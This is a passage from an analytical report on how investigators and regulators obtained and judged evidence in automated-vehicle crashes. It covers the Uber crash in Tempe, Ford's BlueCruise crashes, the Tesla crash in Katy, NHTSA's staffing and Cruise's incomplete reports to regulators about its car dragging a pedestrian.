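| What her phone was playing | Streaming companies' records | Tempe police obtained them; the NTSB examined them | Video showed her placing the phone |
| Whether she could have seen the woman | Night-time observations and a sight-distance analysis | Tempe police and the NTSB | Each supported the other |

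The first row is the weakest, because only Uber had a record of how its software had classified the woman. Volvo's modules could confirm the car's speed but not what the software had predicted. There is no sign that Uber altered the data, and tampering seems unlikely given how damaging the data were to the company. Even so, the NTSB relied on the firm under investigation for the evidence that NTSB staff could least easily check.

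### From the software to the company

Much of the investigation was ordinary inspection. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they had seen people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained operators for this. The company therefore knew about a hazard that its software did not account for.

Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras faced the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators this way breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

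The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight, and failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

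The NTSB could reasonably have listed Uber's design ahead of the operator. It cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and Uber had made an operator its main protection against software that it expected to make mistakes. The NTSB's recommendations did go beyond the operator's distraction. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, and asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies that test automated cars and to evaluate those reports.

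More than six years later, in April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations to NHTSA as open and the agency's response as unacceptable. In two more recommendations, the NTSB had asked Arizona to require applications from companies and have experts review them before issuing permits. It was still waiting for the state's response.

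### Sorting the docket by stage of development

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, used the Tempe docket to test the Forensic AI Life Cycle, their guide to finding evidence in AI systems. The guide has seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. For each stage, it lists the artefacts, or traces, an investigator might find. They drew the stages from 20 existing life-cycle models and the artefacts from published research. They stopped adding to the list once at least three relevant publications had produced no changes.

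They identified 30 AI-related artefacts in the docket's 44 items. By a count of the rows in their table, 26 fall under governance and quality assurance. Of these, 20 are policies or procedures, three are documentation, two are audits and one is a monitoring record. The other four are recorded inputs and outputs from the drive. None of the 30 is a trained model, training data or source code.

This suggests that investigators can learn a great deal about an AI system from ordinary paperwork, but the count exaggerates how much. The whole timeline of the software's decisions counts as one artefact, the same as Uber's seat-belt policy. Seven of the 26 governance artefacts also come from the *Vehicle Automation Report* and describe the driving system itself. They include the rules for predicting paths, which Staeves and colleagues classify as documentation, and the rules for emergency braking,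 which they classify as a procedure. A general inspector could follow both once an engineer had written them down, but it took more specialised knowledge to think of asking what happened to an object's past positions when its label changed.

The paper also sorts forensic questions by whether investigators already have methods to answer them. The table below illustrates the paper's categories with examples from Tempe, which are not in the paper.

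| Methods of analysis | Questions in the paper | Similar questions in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Established methods work | Who was accountable? What did the AI do? Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Who decided to use one operator? When did the software detect the woman? |
| Established methods need adapting | What state were the data in when the developer acquired them? Did someone alter them later? | Did the training data include people pushing bicycles at night? |
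| New methods are needed | How did the data affect the model? What is the model capable of? Which input led to which action? | Why did the software keep changing its label for the woman? |

Staeves and colleagues think investigators can obtain almost all the artefacts with established techniques or adaptations of them. Analysing the artefacts is harder, especially those close to the model. Methods exist for explaining a model's output, but nobody has evaluated their forensic value or measured the uncertainty in their results. The paper therefore advises investigators to begin with governance records and often to leave the model until last. Linking an action to the input that caused it is likely to matter even more with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

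Staeves and colleagues acknowledge that they derived their scheme conceptually and tried it on only one crash, so they cannot show that their list is complete for other kinds of AI. They also did not collect their example crimes systematically, and they used judgement to decide which questions need new methods.

They say they chose Tempe because it involved different stages of the life cycle, but their table barely supports this. Apart from a description of the sensors, which they also count under model integration, every artefact belongs to governance or use. The docket contributed nothing on data acquisition, data preparation, model development or deployment. The exercise shows that the scheme has categories for what the NTSB published, but not whether evidence from the missing stages would have changed the findings.

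### What the NTSB could not explain from the records

The NTSB effectively had grey-box access, because it saw records but not the model's internals. This was enough to explain why the car did not brake, since the causes included rules that Uber's engineers had chosen and could describe, such as discarding past positions and the one-second delay.

The published evidence does not show why the software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. At one point the final report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing the road if they were away from a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk may therefore explain a poor prediction of her path, but not why the software classified her as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The cause may have been the bicycle she was pushing, the darkness, or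 a shortage of similar examples in the training data.

Investigators might have narrowed down the possible explanations by asking Uber to rerun the drive on the original software, and then to change one feature at a time, such as removing the bicycle. They could have done this without interpreting the model's internal workings. Uber evidently had the means to run such tests, because it ran the crash data through a newer version of the software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time.

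That result was useful to Uber, which wanted to show that its changes worked, but it reveals little about the original failure. The new version differed in several ways, and the *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions neither an independent check of the test nor a run with the original software.

The NTSB could defend leaving open the question of why the software made this mistake, because its recommendations did not depend on the answer. It argued that recognising objects is difficult for any automated driving system, so a developer should expect mistakes and protect people from them. This argument is convincing for a test car with an operator on board. If a company had put hundreds of such cars on the road without operators, someone would need to know how often the software made the same mistake, and they could not learn that from a timeline of one crash.

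The NTSB's team had more relevant skills than NHTSA's defect investigators had in 2004. It included specialists in vehicles, human performance, company operations and onboard recorders, as well as staff from the agency's research and engineering office. Becic's title was vehicle automation investigator, so the NTSB had at least one person whose job was to question engineers about systems like Uber's. Neither his report nor the final report identifies anyone on the NTSB's staff as a machine-learning engineer. The party system worked well for facts that investigators could compare with video, phone records or Volvo's data, but they had little choice but to accept Uber's account of how the model behaved.

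The investigators were also fortunate that Uber's engineers recorded the car's trips in detail, because they used the recordings to develop the software. Ordinary customers' cars may store far less, as the NTSB found when it investigated two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system.

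## The Ford BlueCruise crashes: when the data was never recorded

A company that sells finished cars has less reason than Uber did to record every trip in detail, and no American rule requires it to record what a partial automation system was doing before a crash. The NTSB learned how much data could be missing when it investigated two crashes in early 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph.

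The first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, killed the driver of a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of an interstate. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, a Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had pulled up behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The Hyundai and Prius drivers both died. Both Ford drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with automatic steering and allows hands-free driving on mapped highways. A camera on the steering column monitors where the driver is looking. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or swerved.

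The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) mainly blames the drivers. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. In the NTSB's view, both relied too heavily on the automation. Investigators had less success finding out what the automation had detected.

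### What the cars recorded

Each Ford had three modules that stored data on board, and it could also send data to the company through several telematics programs.

| Source | Intended contents | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module | Speed, pedals, steering and seat belt for the last 5 seconds; whether automatic emergency braking was on | Complete | Complete |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of gaze for the last 5 seconds; one photograph of the driver | Complete | Complete |
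| BlueCruise module | What the sensors detected in the last 2 seconds; warnings and braking requests; six small images from the forward camera | No record of the crash | Recorded as designed before impact |
| Telematic One | Speed, location and BlueCruise status, once a second on mapped highways | About 10 minutes, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | Changes in gaze, alerts to the driver and BlueCruise mode | Last entry 6 seconds before impact | Last entry 23 seconds before impact |
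| 911 Assist | Emergency call with crash data, but not BlueCruise status | No call found | Call completed after about 7 minutes |

The worst gap was in San Antonio, where the BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, and the NTSB never found out why. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the module from saving the data. Police video showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so the car still had some power, but the module could still have lost power briefly.

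The airbag module did show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car had not requested braking. But without the missing record, investigators could not tell whether the sensors had failed to detect the Honda or had detected it and treated it as a false alarm. Ford's design explains part of the failure, because above 65 mph the car's cruise control ignores any object that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design to keep cars from braking suddenly for road signs and bridges.

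The evidence about the driver was much better. Telematic Two had recorded alerts for looking away from the road at 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the driver-monitoring module showed that he looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Some of this evidence was available by luck, since Ford collects Telematic Two data from a limited number of randomly selected cars. Owners can also opt out of sharing data without losing BlueCruise.

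Ford had chosen not to record some data. The Mach-E has an optional form of cruise control that reads speed limits from road signs and a digital map, and lets the driver exceed them by up to 20 mph. No recorder stores whether this feature is on or which limit it has detected. The Philadelphia driver was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, where the feature would have allowed at most 65, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. However, the car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75. The inference therefore depends on whether the camera read the temporary signs, which the car did not record.

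### Two seconds in Philadelphia

The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car worked but had stored only two seconds of data from before the impact. At the start of that record, it had detected a moving vehicle about 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right. At 71 mph, the Ford was then about 209 feet from the Elantra, so the moving vehicle was just past the Elantra in the next lane. Tyre marks and a police interview identified it as a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had swerved around the stopped cars and lost control.

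For more than a second after that, the module recorded no vehicle ahead. It registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 49 feet, and gave the detection a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five, where emergency braking required a five. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module does not record whether the car gave one.

Investigators wanted to know when the Genesis had changed lanes. If it moved at the last moment, it had been blocking the driver's and the sensors' view of the Elantra, but if it moved earlier, they could have had a clear view for up to five seconds. The two-second record was too short to show which had happened. The NTSB still concluded that the driver had an adequate opportunity to react, partly because the Elantra could have been visible for almost eight seconds if she had been driving at the speed limit.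 That is a fair criticism of her speed, but it does not establish how much warning she had at 72 mph.

### Why investigators needed Ford

Police in both cities removed the airbag modules and read them without Ford's help. In 2010, by contrast, Toyota had only one tool in the country that could read its crash recorders.

NTSB investigators had the other two modules taken out of the cars, but only Ford could retrieve and decrypt the contents, and for the driver-monitoring module Ford needed a special tool from the supplier. According to the NTSB, neither its own staff nor the police could have established without Ford's help that BlueCruise was on. Investigators also tried to download data from the San Antonio car's infotainment system, but no commercially available hardware could do it.

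Ford was a party to both investigations, and the NTSB describes no outside check of how Ford decoded the data. There are still good reasons to trust the result. The San Antonio driver told police that he had been using BlueCruise, and the Philadelphia driver said her car was in "auto drive" mode. The airbag data, which police read themselves, also matched Ford's data in showing that nobody had braked. Ford also had little to gain from falsely showing that its own system was in control.

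One of the missing records was for the San Antonio driver's second phone, which had an internet-based number owned by Google. The NTSB sent Google several subpoena requests, but Google had provided nothing by the time the report was finished.

### Testing the driver-monitoring camera

In Philadelphia, the driver-monitoring module classified the driver as attentive, with high confidence, throughout the last five seconds. An investigator relying on that classification alone would have concluded that she was watching the road, but she had not reacted to a stopped car, and the module's photograph showed her holding a dark object with curved edges near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB suspected that the object was a phone and that the system could not distinguish looking at it from looking through the windshield.

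Investigators tested this in November 2024 at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, using a parked Mach-E. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the one in the crash photograph, then put a driver in the same posture. They placed markers on the windshield and just below it. The camera's estimate of gaze direction could be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, so they kept the markers far enough from the boundary that this error could not explain a wrong classification. Ford connected a screen that showed the system's classification live.

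The driver looked at each marker, first without a phone and then while holding one horizontally and vertically. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as directed at the front windshield. When he looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system correctly classified his gaze as directed at the instrument panel. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object held between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

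The test involved one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash, and it could not prove that she had been reading her phone. The NTSB concluded only that the system would have let her do so without an alert, which was enough to support a recommendation to change the design.

This was better than in Tempe, where the NTSB had little choice but to accept Uber's account of how its model behaved. The investigators needed to understand human attention and measurement error, but not the software's internal workings. They designed the test themselves but needed Ford's car, tools and live display to run it.

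### How Ford learned of the crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. They must report such a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, if it involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle had to be towed. In 2024 manufacturers had one day to report the most serious cases. NHTSA extended this to five days for all of them in June 2025. Both deadlines run from when the manufacturer learns of the crash.

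Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post about it on an internet forum for Mach-E owners. The company obtained the police report the next day and notified NHTSA. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thanked NHTSA for telling her agency about the crash.

Ford learned that the Philadelphia crash involved BlueCruise a month after it happened. A state police officer investigating the crash had asked the NTSB whether it had any experience with the system, and the NTSB then contacted Ford.

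Ford did have data that could have alerted it to the Philadelphia crash. The car made an automatic emergency call two seconds after the crash, and a telematics program collected information about the call, including that the airbags had deployed. Telematic Two separately recorded that the car was in hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact. Together these records indicated a crash that Ford had to report, but it had not designed its telematics to look for such crashes.

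### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers. Nine other companies reported fewer than ten each.

The NTSB doubts that differences in the cars' performance can explain such a large gap. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents through telematics. Ford learned of one of its own that way, involving a system it was testing, and possibly one other. Most manufacturers rely more on hearing about crashes from customers, insurers or the press, who may not know whether the automation was on. More than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla had lane-centring and could therefore offer Level 2 driving. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes.

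The totals therefore cannot show whose system is safest. A company that never hears about its crashes will look safer than one with better crash reporting. To compare the systems, NHTSA would also need data on how far people drive with them switched on, which the NTSB asked it to collect in 2017. Even Tesla has reported some crashes months late, and NHTSA questioned the company about them in 2025.

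### The event data recorder rule

The federal rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, specifies what a recorder must store if the manufacturer chooses to install one, as manufacturers did in an estimated 99.5% of 2021 passenger vehicles. The required data include speed and braking, but not whether an automated system was driving. The Fords' airbag modules held a few entries about emergency braking because Ford had chosen to include them.

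NHTSA revised the rule in December 2024. Recorders must now store data from the 20 seconds before a crash, up from five, and take ten readings a second instead of two. The new requirements would have given the NTSB a longer history of each Ford's speed, but would not have shown whether BlueCruise was on, what the sensors had detected, or when the Genesis changed lanes.

The Department of Transportation had planned to consider adding automation data to the rule, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires recorders in new cars to store the status of safety systems such as emergency braking and automatic steering, so the obstacle is unlikely to be technical.

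After investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators would need, and asked NHTSA to make sure that new cars recorded them and that investigators could readily obtain them. In 2020 the NTSB rated both agencies' responses unacceptable. It closed those recommendations in its Ford report and replaced them with a new one.

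### The recommendations and the replies

The NTSB made six new recommendations. Three of them ask NHTSA to:

- require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that the Standing General Order covers;
- amend Part 563 so that these cars record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave, and any faults;
- require driver-monitoring systems that can detect repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

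It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring in the same way, to stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and to reduce how far BlueCruise can exceed the speed limit. The sixth recommendation is for the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for the design of Level 2 systems.

Data recorded under the proposal would have shown whether BlueCruise was on, but perhaps not why it failed to brake, because the minimum list of data to record does not include what the sensors detected. The proposal also omits the 2017 request that investigators be able to obtain the data readily. If NHTSA put the new data under the same rule as the airbag data, police might be able to read both, but the recommendation does not specify this.

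The report contains no reply from Ford or NHTSA to these recommendations. During the investigation, Ford's representatives defended its emergency braking, saying they would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake when traveling at high speed in the dark. NHTSA had told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to develop driver monitoring standards by itself. The NTSB was so dissatisfied with NHTSA's past inaction on data recording that it rated the response to its new recommendation unacceptable from the start.

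### The Katy crash and Tesla's data

Investigators had data much sooner after a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 drove straight through the junction at the end of a residential street and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. According to an affidavit reported by TechSpot, he also said he had passed out while changing the music.

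On 22 June Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said the car was traveling at 73 mph and the pedal was still down after the crash. The NTSB announced its investigation two days later (Transport Topics, *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, 2026).

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), came out on 15 July, less than four weeks after the crash. It agreed that the driver had pressed the pedal to 100% and that the car had been travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It cited "electronic data recovered from the vehicle" but did not say who had recovered or decoded it.

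Local reports describe two ways the evidence reached investigators. KPRC (2026) reported that Tesla had given vehicle data to the Harris County Sheriff's Office. According to court records described in Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the driver had agreed to a download of the car's data, including camera footage, speed logs and pedal data. TechSpot reported that investigators had also seized the car's "black box". The NTSB may have used the sheriff's download, Tesla's help or both.

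According to Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, the NTSB preliminarily confirmed Tesla's account. The confirmation is limited because both accounts could come from the same sensors and Tesla software. Downloading the data from the car protects against a company misreporting it, but not against a faulty pedal sensor or a recording error.

Some of the evidence came from sources independent of Tesla. The sheriff's investigators found no stuck accelerator, no floor mat in the way and no mechanical fault, according to KPRC. Security cameras filmed the car, and the preliminary report uses the footage to establish its path. Investigators could also estimate its speed from video, but the report mentions no such estimate. The driver probably did press the accelerator, but none of the published material describes an independent check of the pedal data.

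Fortune (2026) reported that the findings suggested the software was not to blame, but the NTSB has not drawn that conclusion. Its preliminary report states that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving and then overrode it with the pedal, but does not specify whether the software was still steering when the car reached the end of the road. The woman's family is suing Tesla, arguing in part that the system should have detected the end of the road and stopped. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter. The NTSB expects to publish a probable cause 12 to 24 months after it began its investigation.

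Tesla's early statement recalled a dispute from 2018. That March, a Tesla using Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Tesla was a party to the investigation, but it published details from the car's logs, including that the driver's hands had not been on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw because the rules would have stopped it from speaking publicly about Autopilot for a year or more.

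Tesla's complaint was reasonable, because a company may have to wait a long time to answer public accusations about its product. But when only one company can read the data at first, its account may become widely accepted before anyone else can test it. In Katy, Elluswamy posted before the NTSB had opened its investigation, so Tesla was not yet a party and the rule did not apply. The NTSB has since made Tesla a party.

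An independent check matters more in Katy than in the Ford crashes, because Tesla's data supported the company's defence. Ford's data went against its own interest by showing that its system was on. The NTSB made this kind of check after a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in 2021, when it took a similar car to the site to find out which automated functions would switch on there (NTSB, 2021). A similar test in Katy, under controlled conditions, could show how Full Self-Driving responds at the end of a road while a driver holds the accelerator down.

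## The US road-safety regulator since 2015: hiring specialists, the Cruise case and staff cuts

NHTSA can write rules and seek penalties, while the NTSB can only ask for better crash data. In 2010, members of Congress questioned whether NHTSA employed anyone who understood vehicle software. The agency later hired more investigators and opened an office for automated vehicles. During this expansion, in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise sent NHTSA two crash reports that did not mention that a Cruise car had dragged a woman along the road. NHTSA later lost some of the people it had hired.

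### What auditors found after the General Motors recalls

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling 8.7 million cars in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position. This shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths.

NHTSA had considered the air bag failures in 2007 and decided not to investigate. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that in June 2007 GM gave the agency a state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The report identified the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed. Two people in NHTSA's defects office reviewed it, and neither noted the link. Officials told the auditors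 that, at the time, they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy. The employee monitoring the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

NHTSA therefore had an important piece of evidence, but its staff did not know enough about the cars to recognise it. The defects office had 41 people, of whom 13 screened incoming data, 20 investigated and 8 oversaw recalls. About 330 complaints arrived each day, and the first screening set aside roughly 90% of them. NHTSA had written a training plan for the office but had not carried it out. Screeners said they had received little or no training in the subjects they covered, some of which were technically complex. Manufacturers also had to file "early warning" data, such as counts of warranty claims. The office ran statistical tests on these data without working out what results to expect if there were no defect, so it could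 not tell a real trend from chance.

The office relied on manufacturers to report honestly, and its director called this an "honor system". It had the power to inspect their records, but officials said they had never used it to check early warning data. One carmaker left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. NHTSA employees had asked the company about inconsistencies around the start of 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company itself reported the omission in October 2014. Staff also told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote phrases such as "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

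The Inspector General found in *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016) that NHTSA had still not carried out the training plan. After the Toyota inquiry, the agency had agreed to record why an investigation needed outside technical help, but four of the 16 cases of outside help that the auditors examined lacked this record.

### More investigators, but not more investigations

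NHTSA's defects staff grew from 54 to 88 between 2016 and 2021, according to the Inspector General's next major audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). But the number of new investigations barely changed. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and 5 engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 and 4 a year from 2018 to 2021.

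The auditors examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed their deadlines. Preliminary evaluations had a target of 120 days but had been open for 617 days on average. Engineering analyses had a target of a year but averaged 1,001 days. Eleven of the 27 investigations were still open, so the final averages would have been longer. NHTSA has since lengthened both targets, but these averages exceed the new ones too.

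Staff blamed the delays on a surge in correspondence, slow approval by managers, and extensions given to manufacturers to stay on good terms with them. They also said that rejecting the public's petitions tactfully took time. None of these delays came from a lack of technical knowledge, so hiring software engineers would not have prevented them.

The office may have been more productive than it looks from the flat number of investigations. Manufacturers often announce a recall after talking to the office but before it opens a formal investigation, and the office oversaw 966 recalls in 2019. But the auditors also found that the files for 22 of 24 investigations from 2018 and 2019 lacked documents they should have contained, which makes it harder for a new investigator to learn from an earlier case.

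In 2016 NHTSA reorganised its investigators by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system. An investigator could get to know one company well, but none of the five investigative divisions in the 2023 audit specialised in automation. NHTSA now has a division that does, the Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division, which questioned Tesla in 2025.

### Skills the department has not measured

GAO interviewed 15 companies, researchers, safety groups and local officials for its 2020 report on the skills needed to oversee automated vehicles, a sample too small to represent the whole field. An official in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing automated cars, wanted regulators to employ computer programmers or software engineers. NTSB officials suggested that NHTSA look for patterns in data from automated vehicles' crash recorders, as the Federal Aviation Administration already did with aircraft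 data.

The Department of Transportation's personnel office planned to recruit data analysts and update its engineers' skills, but it did not list cybersecurity among the skills it needed for automated technology. The department had left data analysts out of its surveys, so it did not know whether it had enough people for the kind of analysis the NTSB had suggested.

All four of GAO's recommendations were still open in January 2026, more than five years after it made them. The department said it would assess its skill gaps once it had a dedicated workforce planner, but gave no date for filling the post. Congress therefore cannot tell from the department's own assessments whether NHTSA has the right people. The open recommendations do not prove that NHTSA lacks them, because GAO was examining the whole department, which had about 55,000 employees.

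### What the Cruise car did

Cruise, which GM mostly owned, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told officials. Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's video and sensor data. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

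| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.3 before | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| 0.25 before | The software begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 19 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.8 after | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
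| 5.8 after | The software detects a mismatch in the wheels' rotation and starts an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

How the car stopped after a collision depended partly on which side had been hit. The software worked this out from the position of the object it had been tracking just before impact. The woman was lying in the road, and the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software got her position wrong and classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have done after a frontal impact.

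The car was already in that lane, but it kept going because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. It finally stopped in response to the wheel readings, not to the woman, although one of the side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The software followed its rules but had the wrong information about where the woman was. Exponent thought that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

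Exponent was working for Cruise, relied on Cruise's data, and viewed the data with software Cruise had developed. It also lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the driving system. Its explanation for the dragging is still credible because Exponent blamed its own client's software and map.

### What Cruise showed and told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted about the car's movement on the company's internal chat. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been under the car as it moved, he replied that he believed so. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that day.

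NHTSA had asked for a video before its meeting with Cruise, but the advice in Cruise's preparation notes was to "wait until the meeting at least". The notes also record a deputy general counsel's view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about the movement. Otherwise, it planned to play the full 45-second recording from nine cameras and let the video "speak for itself".

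The video call began at 10:30 a.m. Wood tried to play the recording two or three times, but his home internet connection kept interrupting it. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. An NHTSA official asked whether the car's remote assistance staff and its sensors could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, and Wood said yes.

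At 10:59 an NHTSA employee sent Cruise a link for uploading the video, and Cruise sent the full recording at 1:40 p.m. About an hour later it filed the one-day report that the Standing General Order requires. The form calls for a written description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the draft said he did not know about the dragging, but Cruise's policy required the deputy general counsel, who did know, to approve the draft.

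The same paralegal filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review, and the report stated there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed Cruise's driverless cars, met the company half an hour after the NHTSA call ended. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the full recording, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff searched Wood's computer but could not determine which account was right. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers.

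### The penalties and the missing witnesses

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It covered four incidents, two of which had appeared only on social media, not in Cruise's reports. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

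Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports. When it reviewed its earlier crash reports, Cruise found four more that lacked necessary details about the driving system or the incident. The order also required Cruise to report every 90 days, for at least two years, on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. NHTSA could use these regular reports to follow changes in the software instead of waiting for another crash, but it would need staff who could judge whether the benchmarks were sound.

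In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise would pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise carried out a compliance programme.

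This fits badly with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but reveals nothing about GM's.

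Fortune (2024) noted that neither firm established what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening. A Cruise employee had interviewed some of these operators on 10 and 12 October. According to the employee's notes, one said "you could see and hear the bumps", and another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after the December layoffs, and one declined an interview while the other did not reply. NHTSA could have used its subpoena power to make the former employees answer, which a law firm cannot do.

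### Would specialists have exposed the omission sooner?

NHTSA's staff learned of the dragging by watching a recording, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The agency said it discovered the omission after viewing video it had requested, according to a statement quoted in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The California DMV had a branch for autonomous vehicles, but by its own account it learned of the dragging from another agency. NHTSA had the advantage of its own copy of the recording, which staff could watch without relying on Cruise's internet connection or commentary.

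The comparison is weaker if the DMV did see the full video. The dragging was visible in only one of the nine camera views, and someone familiar with these cars might have known to keep watching that view after the first stop.

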